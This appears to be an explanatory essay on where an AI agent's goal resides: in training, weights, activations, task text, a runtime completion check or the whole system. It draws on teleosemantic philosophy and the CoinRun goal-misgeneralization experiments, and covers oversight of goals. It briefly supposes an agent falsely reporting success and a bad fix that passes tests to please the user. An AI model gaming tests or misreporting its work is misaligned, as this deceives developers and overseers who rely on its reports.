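# Where goal representations reside in deployed AI agents

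## The parts of an AI agent and the places its goal could be

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task over many steps, choosing each action based on the results of its earlier ones. Most widely used agents combine a language model, which is a neural network that produces text, with ordinary software that carries out the commands the model writes. People describe these systems by their goals, such as booking a flight or fixing code. These descriptions often help predict what an agent will do next, but they don't identify which part of the system has the goal, and researchers and philosophers disagree about that. Some assign the goal to the process that trained the network, some to the instructions and the program around it, and some to the network's internal states. Others hold that a goal belongs to the agent as a whole and has no location inside it.

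### The thermostat

A thermostat raises the same question in a device with very few parts. A thermometer, the sensor, measures the temperature of the room. A dial stores the temperature that somebody has chosen, which engineers call the set point. A comparator subtracts one from the other, and the result switches a heater on or off. In the example in Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel*, the sensor reads 68 °F and a person has set the dial to 72 °F. The difference is

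$$e = T_{\text{set}} - T_{\text{room}} = 72 - 68 = 4,$$

and because it is positive, the heater runs. A car's cruise control has the same layout. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* adapts its diagram from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control by feedback), with a speedometer as the sensor.

The number on the thermostat's dial works as a target because the comparator measures the room against it and the wiring makes the heater shrink the difference. Most people would say the dial holds the goal, with some reason. On a cold day, if you turn it from 72 to 65, the room settles near 65, though nothing else in the device has changed. But the same dial connected to a display wouldn't heat the room. And if you reverse the wiring, so that the heater runs when the room is too warm, the device can drive the room away from the temperature on the dial. The heater does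 all the warming, but if left running it would heat the room past 72.

A note in DigiVis' *Reflections on Cybernetics* uses a distinction from the cyberneticist Gordon Pask to separate the purpose of the person who set the thermostat from that of the device. The thermostat's purpose *for* its user is a comfortable room, while the purpose *in* the device is to eliminate a difference between two values.

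The dial and the thermometer both carry a temperature, but the device uses them differently. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, the philosopher Zina Ward (2026) calls states that carry information about the world *descriptive* and states that shape what a system does *directive*. She quotes Patrick Butlin's formulation that representations with descriptive content can be true or false, while those with directive content can be satisfied or unsatisfied. In a room at 75 degrees, a thermometer showing 68 is wrong, while a dial set to 72 is only unsatisfied. Ward allows that one state can be both descriptive and directive. Not every directive state represents a goal. Ward calls a state a *trigger* if it reliably causes a single behaviour and represents nothing, and the signal that switches on the heater looks like one.

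A thermostat's goal is easy to locate because its designer gave the target temperature its own part, a dial that the user can turn. A language-model agent has a similar part, the text of its task, but the network that processes the text also has tendencies from its training.

### A coding agent at work

Suppose a developer opens a coding agent in a software project and types, "Make all the tests in this project pass." (Tests are small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended.) The agent has a language model at its core and a *runtime* around it, also called a scaffold or harness. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages what the model sees. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, lists the harness's parts in more detail, including a system prompt (fixed text at the start of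 every call to the model), code that parses the model's requests and routes them to the right tool, and code that extracts the final answer.

The runtime receives the developer's sentence as text and includes it when building the *context*, which is everything the model receives at that step. The sentence is a small part of the context. Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) that the runtime of Codex, the company's coding agent, also supplies general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a statement of what the agent may do to the developer's files, and the name of the current folder. Each message has a role, such as "developer" or "user", that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

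The network then turns the context into output. Its *weights* are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed in use. Its *activations* are numbers it computes afresh for each input, using the weights. The network produces probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws a token at random according to them. Token by token, the model writes some reasoning and then requests an action, such as running the project's tests. The runtime executes the command and adds the result to the context, and the cycle starts again. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same cycle as the archetype for agents of this kind, and treats the division between model and runtime as a theory of where control lies.

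Anthropic's developer documentation describes an almost identical task, fixing the failing tests for a file called auth.ts. On the first turn, the model requests the test command, and three tests fail. On the second, it requests the source and test files. On the third, it edits the source and requests the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it writes a one-sentence report and requests nothing, which ends the loop.

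The conversation has to preserve the task between model calls. Bolin writes that Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, partly so that the server need not store it. The server can reuse earlier computation for unchanged text, but this only makes processing more efficient. If the agent is still working on the tests at its fortieth step, it is because the context at that step, together with the weights, leads the model to continue.

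The thermostat also keeps the reading and the target in separate parts, whereas in the coding agent's context, "three tests fail" and "make all the tests pass" are tokens in one sequence. Role labels help to tell them apart, but the network has to treat the first as a report and the second as something to bring about.

### When the agent stops

In the auth.ts run, nothing outside the model checked whether the task was complete. The loop ended because the model produced a message with no request in it, so a false report of success would have ended it too. The runtime can impose its own limits, such as a maximum number of turns, but these don't depend on whether the tests pass. A limit of two turns would have stopped this run before the edit.

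Claude Code also offers a stricter arrangement, the /goal command. The developer writes a completion condition of up to 4,000 characters, and the condition itself starts the work. According to Anthropic's documentation, after each turn the runtime sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second model, usually a small and fast one, which judges the condition "met", "impossible" or "not yet met". If it is met, the runtime clears the goal. If it is impossible, the runtime clears the goal and records a failure. If it is not yet met, the runtime starts another turn and gives the working model the second model's reason as guidance.

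This resembles a thermostat, with the written condition as the dial, the evaluator as the comparator and the working model as the heater. The thermometer is the weak part because the evaluator runs no commands and opens no files. It can judge only what appears in the conversation, much of which the working model produced. A developer who wants a more reliable reading can have the runtime execute a script that checks the tests directly. Unlike a heater, the working model also has the condition in its own context and chooses its actions accordingly.

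### Policy, reward and value

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its behaviour, a *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The language model's policy maps a context to probabilities for the next token, while the complete agent's policy maps the state of the project to commands and edits. A new runtime can change the agent's policy without changing the model's weights. Once the weights stop changing, the model has a *frozen policy*, though its behaviour still varies with its context.

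*Reward* is the score used in training to make some behaviour more likely. A developer training a coding model might assign 1 when every test passes and 0 otherwise. *Value* is the reward expected from a given state onward. In the usual formula,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_{t} \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ the starting state, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state that is certain to yield a single reward of 1 at step 3 has a value of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73.

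Reinforcement learning conventionally identifies an agent's goal with its reward function. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, regard reward as a notation for a goal. A reward of 7 means nothing alone, and its meaning comes from the preferences among policies that the whole function expresses. They also cite a theorem showing a limit of rewards that depend only on the most recent state. In any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some way to divide the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones so that no such reward gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. An ordinary coding session involves no reward. The developer's agent runs tests and reads the results, but no score adjusts its weights.

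### Six candidate locations

For the agent with the failing tests, the goal could be in any of these places:

- The training process. Training scored the model's attempts and changed the weights until better-scoring behaviour became common. On this view the training did the pursuing, and the deployed model carries out the behaviour that resulted.
- The weights. Training may have left a standing tendency to get tests to pass, one that would appear even in projects where nobody had asked for it.
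- The activations. While the model processes the request, some pattern in its internal numbers may stand for the outcome "all tests pass" and steer the choice of the next command.
- The goal text. The developer's eight words are the nearest thing to a dial. Change "pass" to "run faster" and the same weights produce different work.
- The runtime's completion check. With /goal switched on, a written condition and an evaluator determine whether work continues, even when the working model has reported that it is done.
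- The whole system. Perhaps no single part qualifies. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, distinguishes accounts of agency that rest on behaviour alone ("outcome-directedness") from accounts that require real internal representations ("goal-directedness"). An agent could satisfy an account of the first kind although no part of it represented the outcome.

These places are not independent of one another. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) points out that, unless an experimenter intervenes inside the model, a reply depends only on the weights, the context and the random draw. It concludes that the weights or the context must carry any state of the model. The goal could still reside in the activations, even though they follow from the weights and the context. In the thermostat, the difference of 4 degrees follows entirely from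 the dial and the thermometer, but that difference is what switches on the heater.

### Why the location matters

Claude Code sometimes adds a co-author credit that the user never requested to the changes it saves. According to Anthropic's guide, this habit comes from text that the runtime inserts into the context, and a setting removes it. An engineer who assumed the habit came from the weights and retrained the model would be changing the wrong part. That mistake is minor for a credit line, but it could be serious for an objective that an overseer needs to find and correct.

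| If the goal is in | an overseer should examine | and can change it by | If someone swaps the model, the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| the training process | training examples and rewards | training further | depends on how the new model was trained |
| the weights | behaviour across many contexts, and the network itself | training further or editing the weights | goes with the old model |
| the activations | internal numbers during a run | altering those numbers during a run | has to form again in the new network |
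| the goal text | the context | rewriting the text | stays |
| the completion check | the condition and the verdicts | rewriting the condition or the check | stays |
| the whole system | the complete agent in use | changing a part and testing again | may or may not persist |

Such swaps are routine. Claude Code users can change models mid-session. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents train other models, includes the open-source runtime OpenCode, which works with models from several providers. A developer could therefore replace all of the agent's weights halfway through the job and leave the sentence about the tests in place.

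A new session keeps the weights but drops the conversation. Goal text can also be lost within a session. When the context is nearly full, the runtime replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may not survive. It advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the runtime sends with every request. A /goal condition is more durable than an ordinary message because Claude Code restores an unfinished one when the developer resumes the session. An overseer can't always read everything in the context, either. According to Bolin, when Codex condenses a long conversation, the replacement includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the earlier exchange.

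Where an agent's goals reside also affects what a safety test can establish. Many tests question a bare model and treat its answers as evidence about agents built on it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls the assumption behind this "scaffold-generalization" and considers it strong and unsubstantiated, because a model inside a runtime has different inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing from a model answering questions. Such a test at least examines the right component if the weights hold the agent's goals, but it misses goals that are in the text and the runtime.

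## Teleosemantic accounts of what a goal state represents

To look for a goal in an agent's weights, activations or text, one must first know what makes a state represent an outcome. A pattern of activations is a list of numbers, and something has to make those numbers represent "all tests pass" rather than something else or nothing. According to *teleosemantics*, a family of theories, a state represents what it does because of the functions of the systems that produce or use it, and those functions come mostly from what the systems or their ancestors did in the past. Philosophers developed these theories for animals, but training also keeps some behaviours and discards others according to their results.

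### How functions make error possible

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. A thing's *selected function* is the effect that led evolution, learning or another selection process to keep it. A thing can have a function it cannot carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it secretes none.

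The same gap between function and performance allows for mistakes. Suppose someone sees crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If the person's mental state has the function of responding to cats, newspaper can trigger it without becoming part of what it represents, so the person is mistaken. On a cruder theory, in which a mental state represents whatever causes it, the state would represent "cat or crumpled newspaper" and the person would have made no mistake.

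On a teleosemantic account, a goal state represents the outcome it has the function of bringing about. A state with the function of getting the tests to pass therefore represents that goal even on runs where they fail. If a state instead represented whatever outcome it brought about, a coding agent that broke a project would have had the goal of breaking it, and no agent could fail to achieve its goal. A state's function is a fact about its past, so it doesn't follow that anybody ought to want the tests to pass.

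Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, restates the theory in terms of optimisation in his essay *Teleosemantics!*. In his account, a symbol means whatever something has optimised it to reflect accurately. A map and a territory carry the same amount of information about each other, but the map is about the territory because the mapmaker adjusted the map to fit. With a goal, an agent instead changes the world to fit the representation, as builders change a site to fit an architect's drawing. Demski is interested in honesty, because people need an account of what an AI system's statements mean to tell whether it is deceiving them.

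### Indicators, consumers and desires

Fred Dretske held that a state *indicates* a condition if, in the surroundings at hand, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor only where nothing but visitors rings doorbells. A state can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold, but a representation can be wrong, so Dretske equated representing with having the *function* of indicating. A state can acquire that function through learning, when it comes to cause a movement because of what it indicates. If a rat gets food for pressing a lever only while a light is on, an inner state that indicates the light comes to cause the pressing, and from then on it has the function of indicating the light.

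This account suits trained networks because the recruiting happens during an individual's learning. But the rat's state represents a condition, that the light is on, while a goal state has to represent an outcome.

Ruth Millikan's theory covers both representations that describe and those that direct. She separates the system that produces a representation from its *consumer*, the system that uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Even if many splashes are false alarms, a splash means danger because diving in response has helped beavers when there was danger. A honeybee's dance both describes where the nectar is and sends other bees there. Millikan calls such states *pushmi-pullyu* representations. Unlike a thermostat, a simple network could work like the dance, with one state that both reports where the exit is and drives movement towards it, so that no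 part of the network held only the goal.

In David Papineau's theory, a desire's content is the effect it has the biological purpose of producing, and beliefs get their contents from the desires they serve. If a desire for food and a belief together send someone to the fridge, the belief's content is whatever must be true for the trip to satisfy the desire, which in this case is that there is food in the fridge.

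In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) uses *specific* functions to explain why not every desire is for survival or reproduction, even though evolution favours both. A component's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. The heart's is pumping, although pumping also serves survival. A desire for water has performed its specific function once water is in the body, even if a faulty stomach then makes the water useless. Similarly, a state in a coding model might help to earn reward in training while having the narrower specific function of getting tests to pass.

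New desires are harder for Papineau to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots for horns. Probably nobody has wanted this before, so no past success can explain the desire's content. An agent's goal of fixing the tests in a project that began this morning is new in the same way. One reply is that new desires combine older concepts, each with its own history. Another uses Millikan's idea of a *derived* function. The mechanism that colours an octopus's skin has the function of hiding the animal, so even a new pattern has the function of hiding the octopus in its current surroundings. Similarly, if training favoured a mechanism that turns instructions into matching internal states, a state formed in response to a new instruction would get its content from that instruction.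 Experiments would have to establish whether language models contain such a mechanism.

### Shea's task functions

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, sets beliefs and desires aside and looks at simpler states, such as those that guide a reaching arm. These are closer to a network's activations. He begins with what a system does. An outcome is a *task function* of a system if it meets two conditions:

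- The system produces the outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of different relevant external conditions.
- Evolution or learning from feedback has stabilised the outcome, or the outcome has helped to keep an organism alive, or somebody designed the system to produce it.

A squirrel that gets nuts from a feeder despite wind, falls and a "squirrel-proof" collar meets the first condition. A ball that shakes itself constantly doesn't, even if it reaches the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, because its shaking doesn't depend on any input. A system can meet the condition without using different means on different occasions, as a plant can if it responds to several signs of the season and then scatters its seeds in every direction. Some philosophers, however, require varied means for behaviour to be goal-directed.

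Under the second condition, recent learning can create functions that evolution never favoured. A child who learns to clap because a parent smiles acquires the function of making the parent smile. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate its brain's reward centres acquires a function that does nothing for its survival.

Shea illustrates the account with a machine that moves along a line. One internal register, $r$, tracks its position. Another, $t$, holds a fixed number. Like a thermostat, the machine compares the two, and the difference, $t - r$, sets the speed of its wheels. With $t = 10$, it moves forward from position 4, moves back if someone pushes it to 13, and stops at 10.

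So far the machine reaches position 10 robustly, but nothing makes this its task. Now suppose that $t$ changes at random from time to time until the machine stops at a charger, and that charging fixes $t$ at its current value. The machine now goes to 10 because doing so recharged it before, so reaching 10 has become a task function. If a fault later sends it to 14, it has failed. Without that history, nothing would determine whether stopping at 14 was a failure or a new task.

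The machine succeeds by exploiting relations between its internal states and the world. Shea distinguishes correlation, such as that between $r$ and position, from structural correspondence, such as that between a map and a town. For example, cells for neighbouring places in a rat's hippocampus tend to be active together, and the rat can use this pattern to compare routes. A state represents the condition that most directly (in Shea's term, without *mediation*) explains how the system performs its task.

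He distinguishes descriptive from directive states by their role in that explanation. A state has the directive content "produce C" if it helps the system perform its task by bringing C about. It has the descriptive content "C obtains" if it helps because C holds when the state occurs, for some reason other than the state's role in producing C. Unlike a descriptive state, a directive state has no use if C already holds. A motor command to raise an arm has both kinds of content, because the muscles that keep the body balanced also use it as a sign that the arm is about to go up.

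Directive states can also concern ends or means. Shea contrasts *get sugar*, which selects an outcome, with *move the right hand to this position*, which selects a way to achieve it. In a coding agent, the counterparts would be a state for "all tests pass" and one for "run the test command". Only the first is a good candidate for the agent's objective.

The whole account depends on success and failure. Rupert (2021), in a reply to Shea's book that shares its title, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, thinks this misdescribes the science. Cognitive scientists also study people who throw a broken can-opener across the room, or who write "lamp" after a subliminal glimpse of "stamp". They use representations to explain such behaviour, though it is hard to say what would count as success. The objection seems weaker for goals than for other states, since an agent can always meet or miss a goal.

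### Which history counts for a trained network

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, they adjust its weights so that it better predicts the next token in a large body of text. In *fine-tuning*, they adjust the weights again, often by reinforcement learning from people's ratings or automatic checks. Then they choose which version to release. Each stage favours different effects, so each might give the same state a different function.

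Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), treat training as artificial selection and the trained weights as a record of the functions it selected for. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière are more cautious in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They note wide agreement that language models go through something like learning, but say it is less clear whether this is the relevant kind of selection. That question matters less under Shea's definition, which counts learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right.

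Pretraining looks like a poor source of goals about the world. Iwan Williams argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) that pretraining stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations. It does nothing to discourage a false sentence when that sentence is the probable one. Jumbly Grindrod, applying Millikan's theory in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), also finds it hard to identify a function in pretraining that concerns particular things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for limited domains, such as a game whose recorded moves appear often enough in the training text.

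That debate is mainly about descriptive states, but it has a consequence for goals. Text is full of people pursuing goals, and tracking those goals helps a model predict what comes next. Suppose a pretrained model has a state that occurs when the programmer in a transcript wants the tests to pass. Pretraining would have kept that state because it helps to predict what the programmer types, so it would be a descriptive state about someone else's goal.

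Reinforcement learning could give the same state a new function. If developers reward the model when tests pass, and the state helps to make them pass, then training now preserves the state because it brings about an outcome. Some philosophers of biology hold that only recent selection determines function, which is why a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. On that principle, the later stage of training would override the earlier one. But the new function depends on the type of reward. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a conference paper on teleosemantics, argues that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and annotations, rather than towards the world. By similar reasoning, rewards based on human ratings might give a state the function of earning good ratings, whether or not the work is good.

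Choosing which model to release is a coarser kind of selection. A developer who compares five trained models and releases one has selected a whole model for its overall behaviour. This explains why the model is in use, but usually not why it has a particular pattern of activations. Shea would probably classify the choice as part of design. He accepts design as a source of task functions but sets it aside because the content it provides derives from the designer's mind.

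In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) consider three kinds of purpose that should perhaps fix the contents of an AI system's states. The purpose could come from the designers' intentions, it could be the system's own persistence (or whatever corresponds to survival for software), or it could belong to the humans and the AI as a combined system. They don't choose among these, but suggest preferring whichever would give human interpreters the most knowledge.

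For a coding agent, the options often coincide. Its designers wanted it to write working code, working code keeps it in use, and the developer and agent are together trying to produce working software. The options differ when the agent finds a bad fix that passes the tests and pleases the user. That fix helps keep the agent in use, at least for a while, but doesn't serve the other two purposes.

The persistence option resembles a rival theory that does not rely on selection history. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama derive norms from how a living system currently maintains itself. On their account, the heart's function is to pump because the other organs currently depend on its pumping, and it depends on them in turn. They extend this account to behaviour, where habits strengthen with use and come to depend on one another. A goal is a temporary constraint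 on how an organism coordinates its habits.

A deployed model fits this theory badly because engineers and data centres keep it running, and its frozen weights don't strengthen with use. If Barandiaran and Rama are right, such a model probably has no goals of its own, whatever its training rewarded. Shea agrees that self-maintenance can create functions in organisms but denies that it is the only source. For example, some male spiders mate with females that then eat them, and this mating behaviour clearly has a function other than the male's survival.

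#### Swampman and identical weights

Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself that forms by pure coincidence in a swamp. Swampman would talk and act as Davidson did, but he has no history of selection, so on standard teleosemantic theories he has no beliefs or desires, which many people find absurd. Defenders often compare goals to water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but wasn't H₂O wouldn't be water, and in the same way Swampman could appear to have goals without the history that makes a state a goal. Shea takes a milder view, accepting that Swampman starts with no contents but expecting him to acquire them as he learns from feedback and as his behaviour keeps him alive.

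An artificial counterpart would be a network whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match a trained model's exactly. An ordinary copy of a model is different because its weights share the original's history. The random network would fix failing tests just as well as the trained model, but it isn't clear that Shea's remedy applies to it, since frozen weights don't learn and his survival condition covers only organisms. The network might gain functions if developers kept it because of what it does. It might also gain them within a session, since Grindrod reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest examples in a model's context can supply functions.

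This is a serious limitation for an overseer. Given the same context, the random network and the trained one assign the same probabilities to every next token, so if only one of them has a goal, an overseer cannot use that difference to predict what either will do next. Teleosemanticists can reply that without a history there is no fact about whether a given output is a failure. That may be so, but an overseer usually wants a prediction as well.

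### The coin at the end of the level

An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows how hard it can be to infer a goal from a training history. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game. A character starts at the far left of a level full of obstacles, and the only reward is for collecting a coin at the far right.

Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, next to a wall, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports results for a similar agent trained on 100,000 levels. With the coin placed randomly, this agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper's authors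 think the small advantage may come from skill at avoiding hazards, since the agent ran straight past coins.

Let $R$ be 1 when the character collects the coin and 0 otherwise, and let $R'$ be 1 when it reaches the right-hand end and 0 otherwise. In training the two happened together, so $R$ and $R'$ were equal. Suppose a state in the network drives the character right until it reaches the wall. Is the state's function to reach the coin or to reach the end?

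A first answer is that training selects a behaviour for the effects that cause reward. The coin produced the reward and the wall at the end of the level didn't, so on this view reaching the wall was a side effect, like the sound a heart makes. But the character got the coin by reaching the end, so both steps helped cause training to keep the behaviour. The causal answer therefore leaves open which step the state represents.

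Dretske found the same difficulty in bacteria. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria's history doesn't settle whether the magnets then misrepresent where the safe sediment is or correctly indicate the local magnetic field. In the coin network, a state that responds to the wall indicated both the wall and the coin throughout training, so Dretske's theory doesn't clearly determine which of them the state represents.

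Millikan's theory supports the view that the goal state represents the coin. She looks to the condition that made the behaviour succeed, and running to the end succeeded because the coin was there. Shea's theory probably gives the same result. He holds that when a macaque reaches for a grape, getting the grape directly stabilises the behaviour and moving the arm doesn't. Getting the coin plays the same role for the network as getting the grape does for the macaque. The network reached the coin robustly across many training levels, so reaching it qualifies as a task function. When the experimenters move the coin, the network fails because its surroundings no longer match those it learned in.

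Other versions imply that the state represents the end of the level. Karen Neander argues that selection can't favour a sensitivity that a system never had. Her theory concerns perception, but the same reasoning applies here. If the network's movements never depended on where the coin was, training can't have selected it for tracking the coin. Papineau's account of specific functions may support the same conclusion. If the state's immediate function is to bring the character to the wall, the state hasn't malfunctioned when the coin is missing, just as thirst hasn't malfunctioned when the stomach is faulty.

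Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, doubts that there is a fact about what a state represents. She criticizes Shea's account of the frog, whose eye contains cells that fire at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Shea concludes that the cells represent nutritious flying objects, because their nutritional value most directly explains why snapping at them helped frogs. Egan replies that the cells' correlations with flies, dark moving things and food are equally real, and that theorists prefer the most direct explanation because they find it convenient. Applied to CoinRun, her argument would leave only the facts that training rewarded the coin and that the network runs to the end of the level.

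"Coin" describes what the training reward was for, which gives a developer grounds for calling the test behaviour a failure, but "end" better predicts where the character will go. A theory that assigns the goal by what was rewarded in training can therefore attribute to the network a goal that it will not pursue once conditions change.

More varied training reduces the disagreement. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication and extension, reports that a network trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. Running to the wall no longer guaranteed the reward during that training, so both the training history and the network's behaviour support interpreting the coin as the goal.

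All of these verdicts depend on the original network having a state that represents some outcome, and it may not have one. A network that has learned to keep moving right and jump over whatever is in the way could produce the same behaviour without representing either the coin or the end.

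## Functional tests that separate a goal state from a mere trigger

Deciding whether the CoinRun network represents any outcome requires an account of what a state must do inside a system to count as a representation. The philosopher William Ramsey called giving such an account the *job description challenge*. As Ward explains, Ramsey distinguished what makes a state work as a representation from what gives it its particular content. The dispute over whether a CoinRun state means "coin" or "end" is about content, and it assumes that the state represents something.

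Ramsey wanted an account of representation that fits things people already call representations, such as maps and compass needles, without letting in too much. The immune system responds reliably to infections, but it would be odd to say that its job is to represent them. He concluded that a brain cell doesn't represent something just because that thing reliably activates it. Critics think he dismissed such detectors too quickly, and Ward doesn't take a side. She is concerned with the equivalent mistake of treating a state that merely triggers behaviour as a representation. Ramsey's example is a door stop, which stops a door without representing the instruction "stop moving here".

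### Why the usual answers leave out goals

An agent's goal of getting the tests to pass has to operate while they are failing, when there is no passing result to track. This is a problem for the view, held by many philosophers, that a state represents a thing by tracking it or by having the function of tracking it, though that view works for a thermometer.

Others hold that a state represents something if a system uses it as a stand-in while reasoning, as someone might work out how to pack a box by imagining the items in different positions. Ward finds it less clear what a directive state would stand in for. Ramsey suggested to her that a person reasoning this way can conclude either that the world is like the stand-in or that the world should become like it. Ward thinks this may be the best way to extend the idea to goals, but it doesn't yet give researchers a way to identify which states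 in a network work that way.

Ward builds instead on theories that link perception to constancy. In Tyler Burge's theory, animals perceive an object's size, rather than just registering light, because they can represent the size as the same while the object moves closer or farther away. The perceptual state is *decouplable* from any particular stimulation of the eye. Ward finds a counterpart for goals in behaviour, since a goal isn't a response to the outcome it represents and so can't be decouplable in quite that sense.

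### One outcome through different behaviours

On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. Her main example is a state in a monkey's premotor cortex, a brain area that helps prepare movements. This state causes the monkey to grasp, but the movements differ depending on where the hand starts, what shape the object is and whether a finger is injured. Saying that the state represents grasping helps explain why the monkey succeeds in all these conditions, because no single movement is common to them.

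A motor neuron in the spinal cord also causes movement, but only by firing and releasing a chemical where it meets the muscle, which makes the muscle contract. Saying that it represents the command "contract" would add nothing to this explanation. The heart is a trigger for the same reason, since it can distribute oxygen and nutrients only by contracting to pump blood.

A contribution is *specific* if, roughly, fine changes in the state produce fine changes in the outcome. Some states of the cerebellum keep the body balanced, and nobody can throw a ball without balance. But these states support almost any action, so they don't represent "throw the ball". In a language model, activations that keep the output grammatical would be similarly nonspecific.

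The outcome can be as small as closing the fingers on a cup or as large as buying a train ticket. Ward also counts the intention to get the last ingredient for dinner as a directive representation, and someone with that intention might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. Grasping is the outcome of the premotor state, but it is only one of the behaviours involved in getting dinner made.

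A goal state needs only the capacity to work through different behaviours. A state that has always produced the same grasp still qualifies as a goal state if it would produce a different one after the loss of a finger. Watching a system in familiar conditions may therefore not be enough to classify its states, and a researcher may have to change the conditions or alter the state directly.

In CoinRun, a state that could only make the character move right would be a trigger. If the state could also send the character left around an obstacle to reach the wall, it would represent the end of the level, regardless of what training had rewarded. Ward defines goal representations by causes rather than history, so a randomly generated network with a trained model's exact weights would have the same ones. This definition suits an overseer who wants to predict behaviour. Ward notes that a teleosemanticist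 could adapt her idea by requiring that the state have the *function* of bringing about the outcome.

### Price's alternative

The philosopher Carolyn Price also connects goals with flexibility, but of a different kind. On one reading of her account, a system represents goals only if it selects movements that serve different functions on different occasions. People raise an arm to greet a friend or to shield their eyes, so explaining why someone raised an arm requires citing the goal it served that time. The blood's movement always has the same function, so we can explain it without citing a goal.

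Ward objects that this ignores what happens inside the system. A bacterium's whip-like tail sometimes moves it towards food and sometimes away from danger. If that were enough, even the simplest bacterium would need goal representations.

On a second reading, Price also requires that different internal states prompt the movement when it serves different functions. The same flying movement might take a honeybee to different locations, depending on the wind, and a different dance would have prompted the movement in each case. Ward agrees that the dance is a directive representation, but for nearly the opposite reason: one dance can prompt many different flights, depending on the wind, that all end in the same place. She sees no reason why the dance's status should depend on whether other dances exist.

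The accounts disagree about whether a system with a single purpose can represent a goal. Price denies that a navigation system does so if all it ever does is return an animal to its birthplace to mate. Ward thinks it could, for example if one state makes the animal swim when it is in water and fly when it is in the air. A model trained only to fix failing tests would be a similar case. Price's account would rule out a goal representation because the model's function doesn't vary, while Ward's would allow one if the model could get the tests to pass in several ways.

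### How finely to count behaviours

If behaviours are divided finely enough, the standard examples of triggers count as representations. A motor neuron meets its muscle at several junctions, and releasing the chemical at some rather than others could count as a different way of making the muscle contract. A heart beating 80 times a minute could be doing something different from one beating 90 times. Ward points out that theories of perception have the same difficulty, since an object one millimetre farther away could count as a new stimulus.

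Ward sketches two replies. In the first, whether two behaviours count as different depends on the purpose of the explanation. Scientists rarely care which junctions release the chemical, so they would count one behaviour. The drawback is that a state might be a representation in one research project and not in another. The second reply uses Millikan's idea of a consumer and counts two behaviours as different only if the state's consumer treats them differently. Ward concedes that this may lead to another counting problem or to circularity.

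Work on signalling games suggests a different objection. In these games, a sender observes the world and sends a signal to a receiver, which then acts. Following David Lewis, several philosophers hold that a signal is a command when the receiver always acts on it in the same way. They therefore treat tight coupling to behaviour as the mark of a command, whereas Ward requires loose coupling. She replies that these philosophers assume the signal is a representation and ask only whether it commands or describes. If tight coupling were the test of whether something represents at all, the heart would again qualify, because the blood circulates every time it beats.

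Ward's standard also excludes many states that neuroscientists describe as representing motor commands or goals. She accepts this because she thinks researchers use the word "represent" too loosely.

### Changing what an outcome is worth

Psychologists have another test, *outcome devaluation*, that doesn't require access to an animal's internal states. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual design. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then separately pair the pellets with a drug that makes the rat ill, so it comes to dislike them. Control rats receive the pellets and the drug on different days. Finally, the rats can press the lever again, but no pellets arrive.

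Withholding the pellets is essential, because otherwise the rat could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Without them, it has a reason to press less than the controls only if it connects pressing with the pellets and no longer wants them. If it does press less, its pressing is *goal-directed*. If it keeps pressing even though it would refuse the pellets, the pressing is a *habit*, a response to the situation rather than to the expected food.

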